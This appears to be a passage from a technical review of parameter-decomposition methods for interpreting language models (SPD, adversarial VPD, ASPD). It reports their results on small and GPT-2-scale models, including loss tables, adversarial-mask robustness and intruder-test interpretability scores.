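APD was also impractical for larger models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components should be active, and APD's gradient-based estimates of each component's effect can be badly wrong.

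*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix separately into "subcomponents". Each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along one direction, as A and B do. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can handle superposition.

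A small network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, anything from 0.4 to 1. Training pushes the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, and pushes the masked network to give the same output as the original. A penalty on g pushes SPD to treat as many subcomponents as possible as unimportant.

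The random masks matter because removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is too weak a test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the output. A decomposition could also pass this test by memorising a separate subcomponent for every training text. Under random masks, the subcomponents for other texts would be partly switched on and would change the output.

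SPD recovered the expected parts of the networks used to test APD and of two harder networks on which APD had struggled. All of these networks were tiny, and the researchers had to use the known answers to decide which subcomponents to group together.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes the test stricter by using masks found by gradient ascent as well as random ones. These masks change the output as much as possible while leaving the important subcomponents alone. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, since a single subcomponent could otherwise combine several unrelated functions.

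Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

The last column of the table gives the share of the original model's training after which it had reached the same loss.

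| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All of them, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The full set of subcomponents almost reproduces the model, but the small groups meant to explain each prediction do much worse. Their loss equals the model's loss less than an eighth of the way through training.

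The decomposition also fails against a stronger adversary. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents have a large effect on the output. Complete resistance may be an unreasonable requirement, because an adversary can add up many tiny overlaps that never matter in practice, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough.

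VPD's treatment of attention is more promising, since attribution graphs usually leave attention patterns unexplained. VPD splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents. One pair made several heads attend to recent tokens, including some that researchers would not have labelled previous-token heads. Removing that pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

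VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers allowed from half to four times the original number of subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time (by a slightly stricter count than before). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use kept growing with the size of the transcoder. The number of parts VPD finds therefore seems not to depend on an arbitrary choice of how many to allow, though this doesn't prove that they are the right parts.

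To test editing, the researchers changed what a single emoticon subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked with some side effects, but fine-tuning with LoRA did better. The researchers admit that they picked a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine parameter decomposition with a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE). In their method, ASPD, each SAE feature switches one weight component on or off. The features are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, and the active components are trained to reproduce the weight matrix's output. This gives each matrix its own training target, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

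They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the attention layers and MLPs of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. GPT-2 small seems to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed throughout. They also tried larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, but decomposed only one matrix in each.

Decomposing the weights of GPT-2 small revealed components inside the known heads of the indirect-object circuit. Removing a pair of query and key components from one S-inhibition head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. The decomposition wasn't always fine enough. In an induction head, one component responded to the token after any name, although the task depends on the token after a particular name.

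An intruder test compares how easy the components are to interpret. A language model is given four passages that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. The table shows the results for one matrix from each model.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a division of the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
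| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance values. This is a bad sign for using VPD on larger models, but it isn't decisive, because Cao and colleagues developed a competing method. They also used VPD to decompose a single matrix, which may not suit a method designed to work on a whole network.

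ASPD scores better, but its training doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, or require that the inactive ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's objectives for these two properties and left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. ASPD's components may therefore be easier to name but no closer to how the network itself divides up the computation.

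### Readable networks or decomposed ones

A circuit in a weight-sparse model consists of the model's own neurons and weights, so it has no reconstruction error. Researchers can still choose the wrong nodes or misunderstand what those nodes do, but the parts can't be artifacts of a second network. However, the model they have explained is weak and expensive, and nobody would use it for any other purpose.

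Parameter decomposition works on already trained models. With VPD, the subcomponents and a small remainder always add up exactly to the original weights, a guarantee that SAEs and transcoders lack. But the guarantee covers only the complete set. VPD estimates which subcomponents matter on a given input, and the adversarial tests show that this estimate can be badly wrong.

Neither approach has clearly produced parts that are easier to name than SAE features. Gao and colleagues measured the size of their circuits and interpreted only a few by hand. In Bushnaq and colleagues' own intruder test, VPD subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoder features about as easy to interpret as SAE features. VPD's advantage, if it has one, is therefore that it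 explains attention and ties each part to weights that a researcher can edit.
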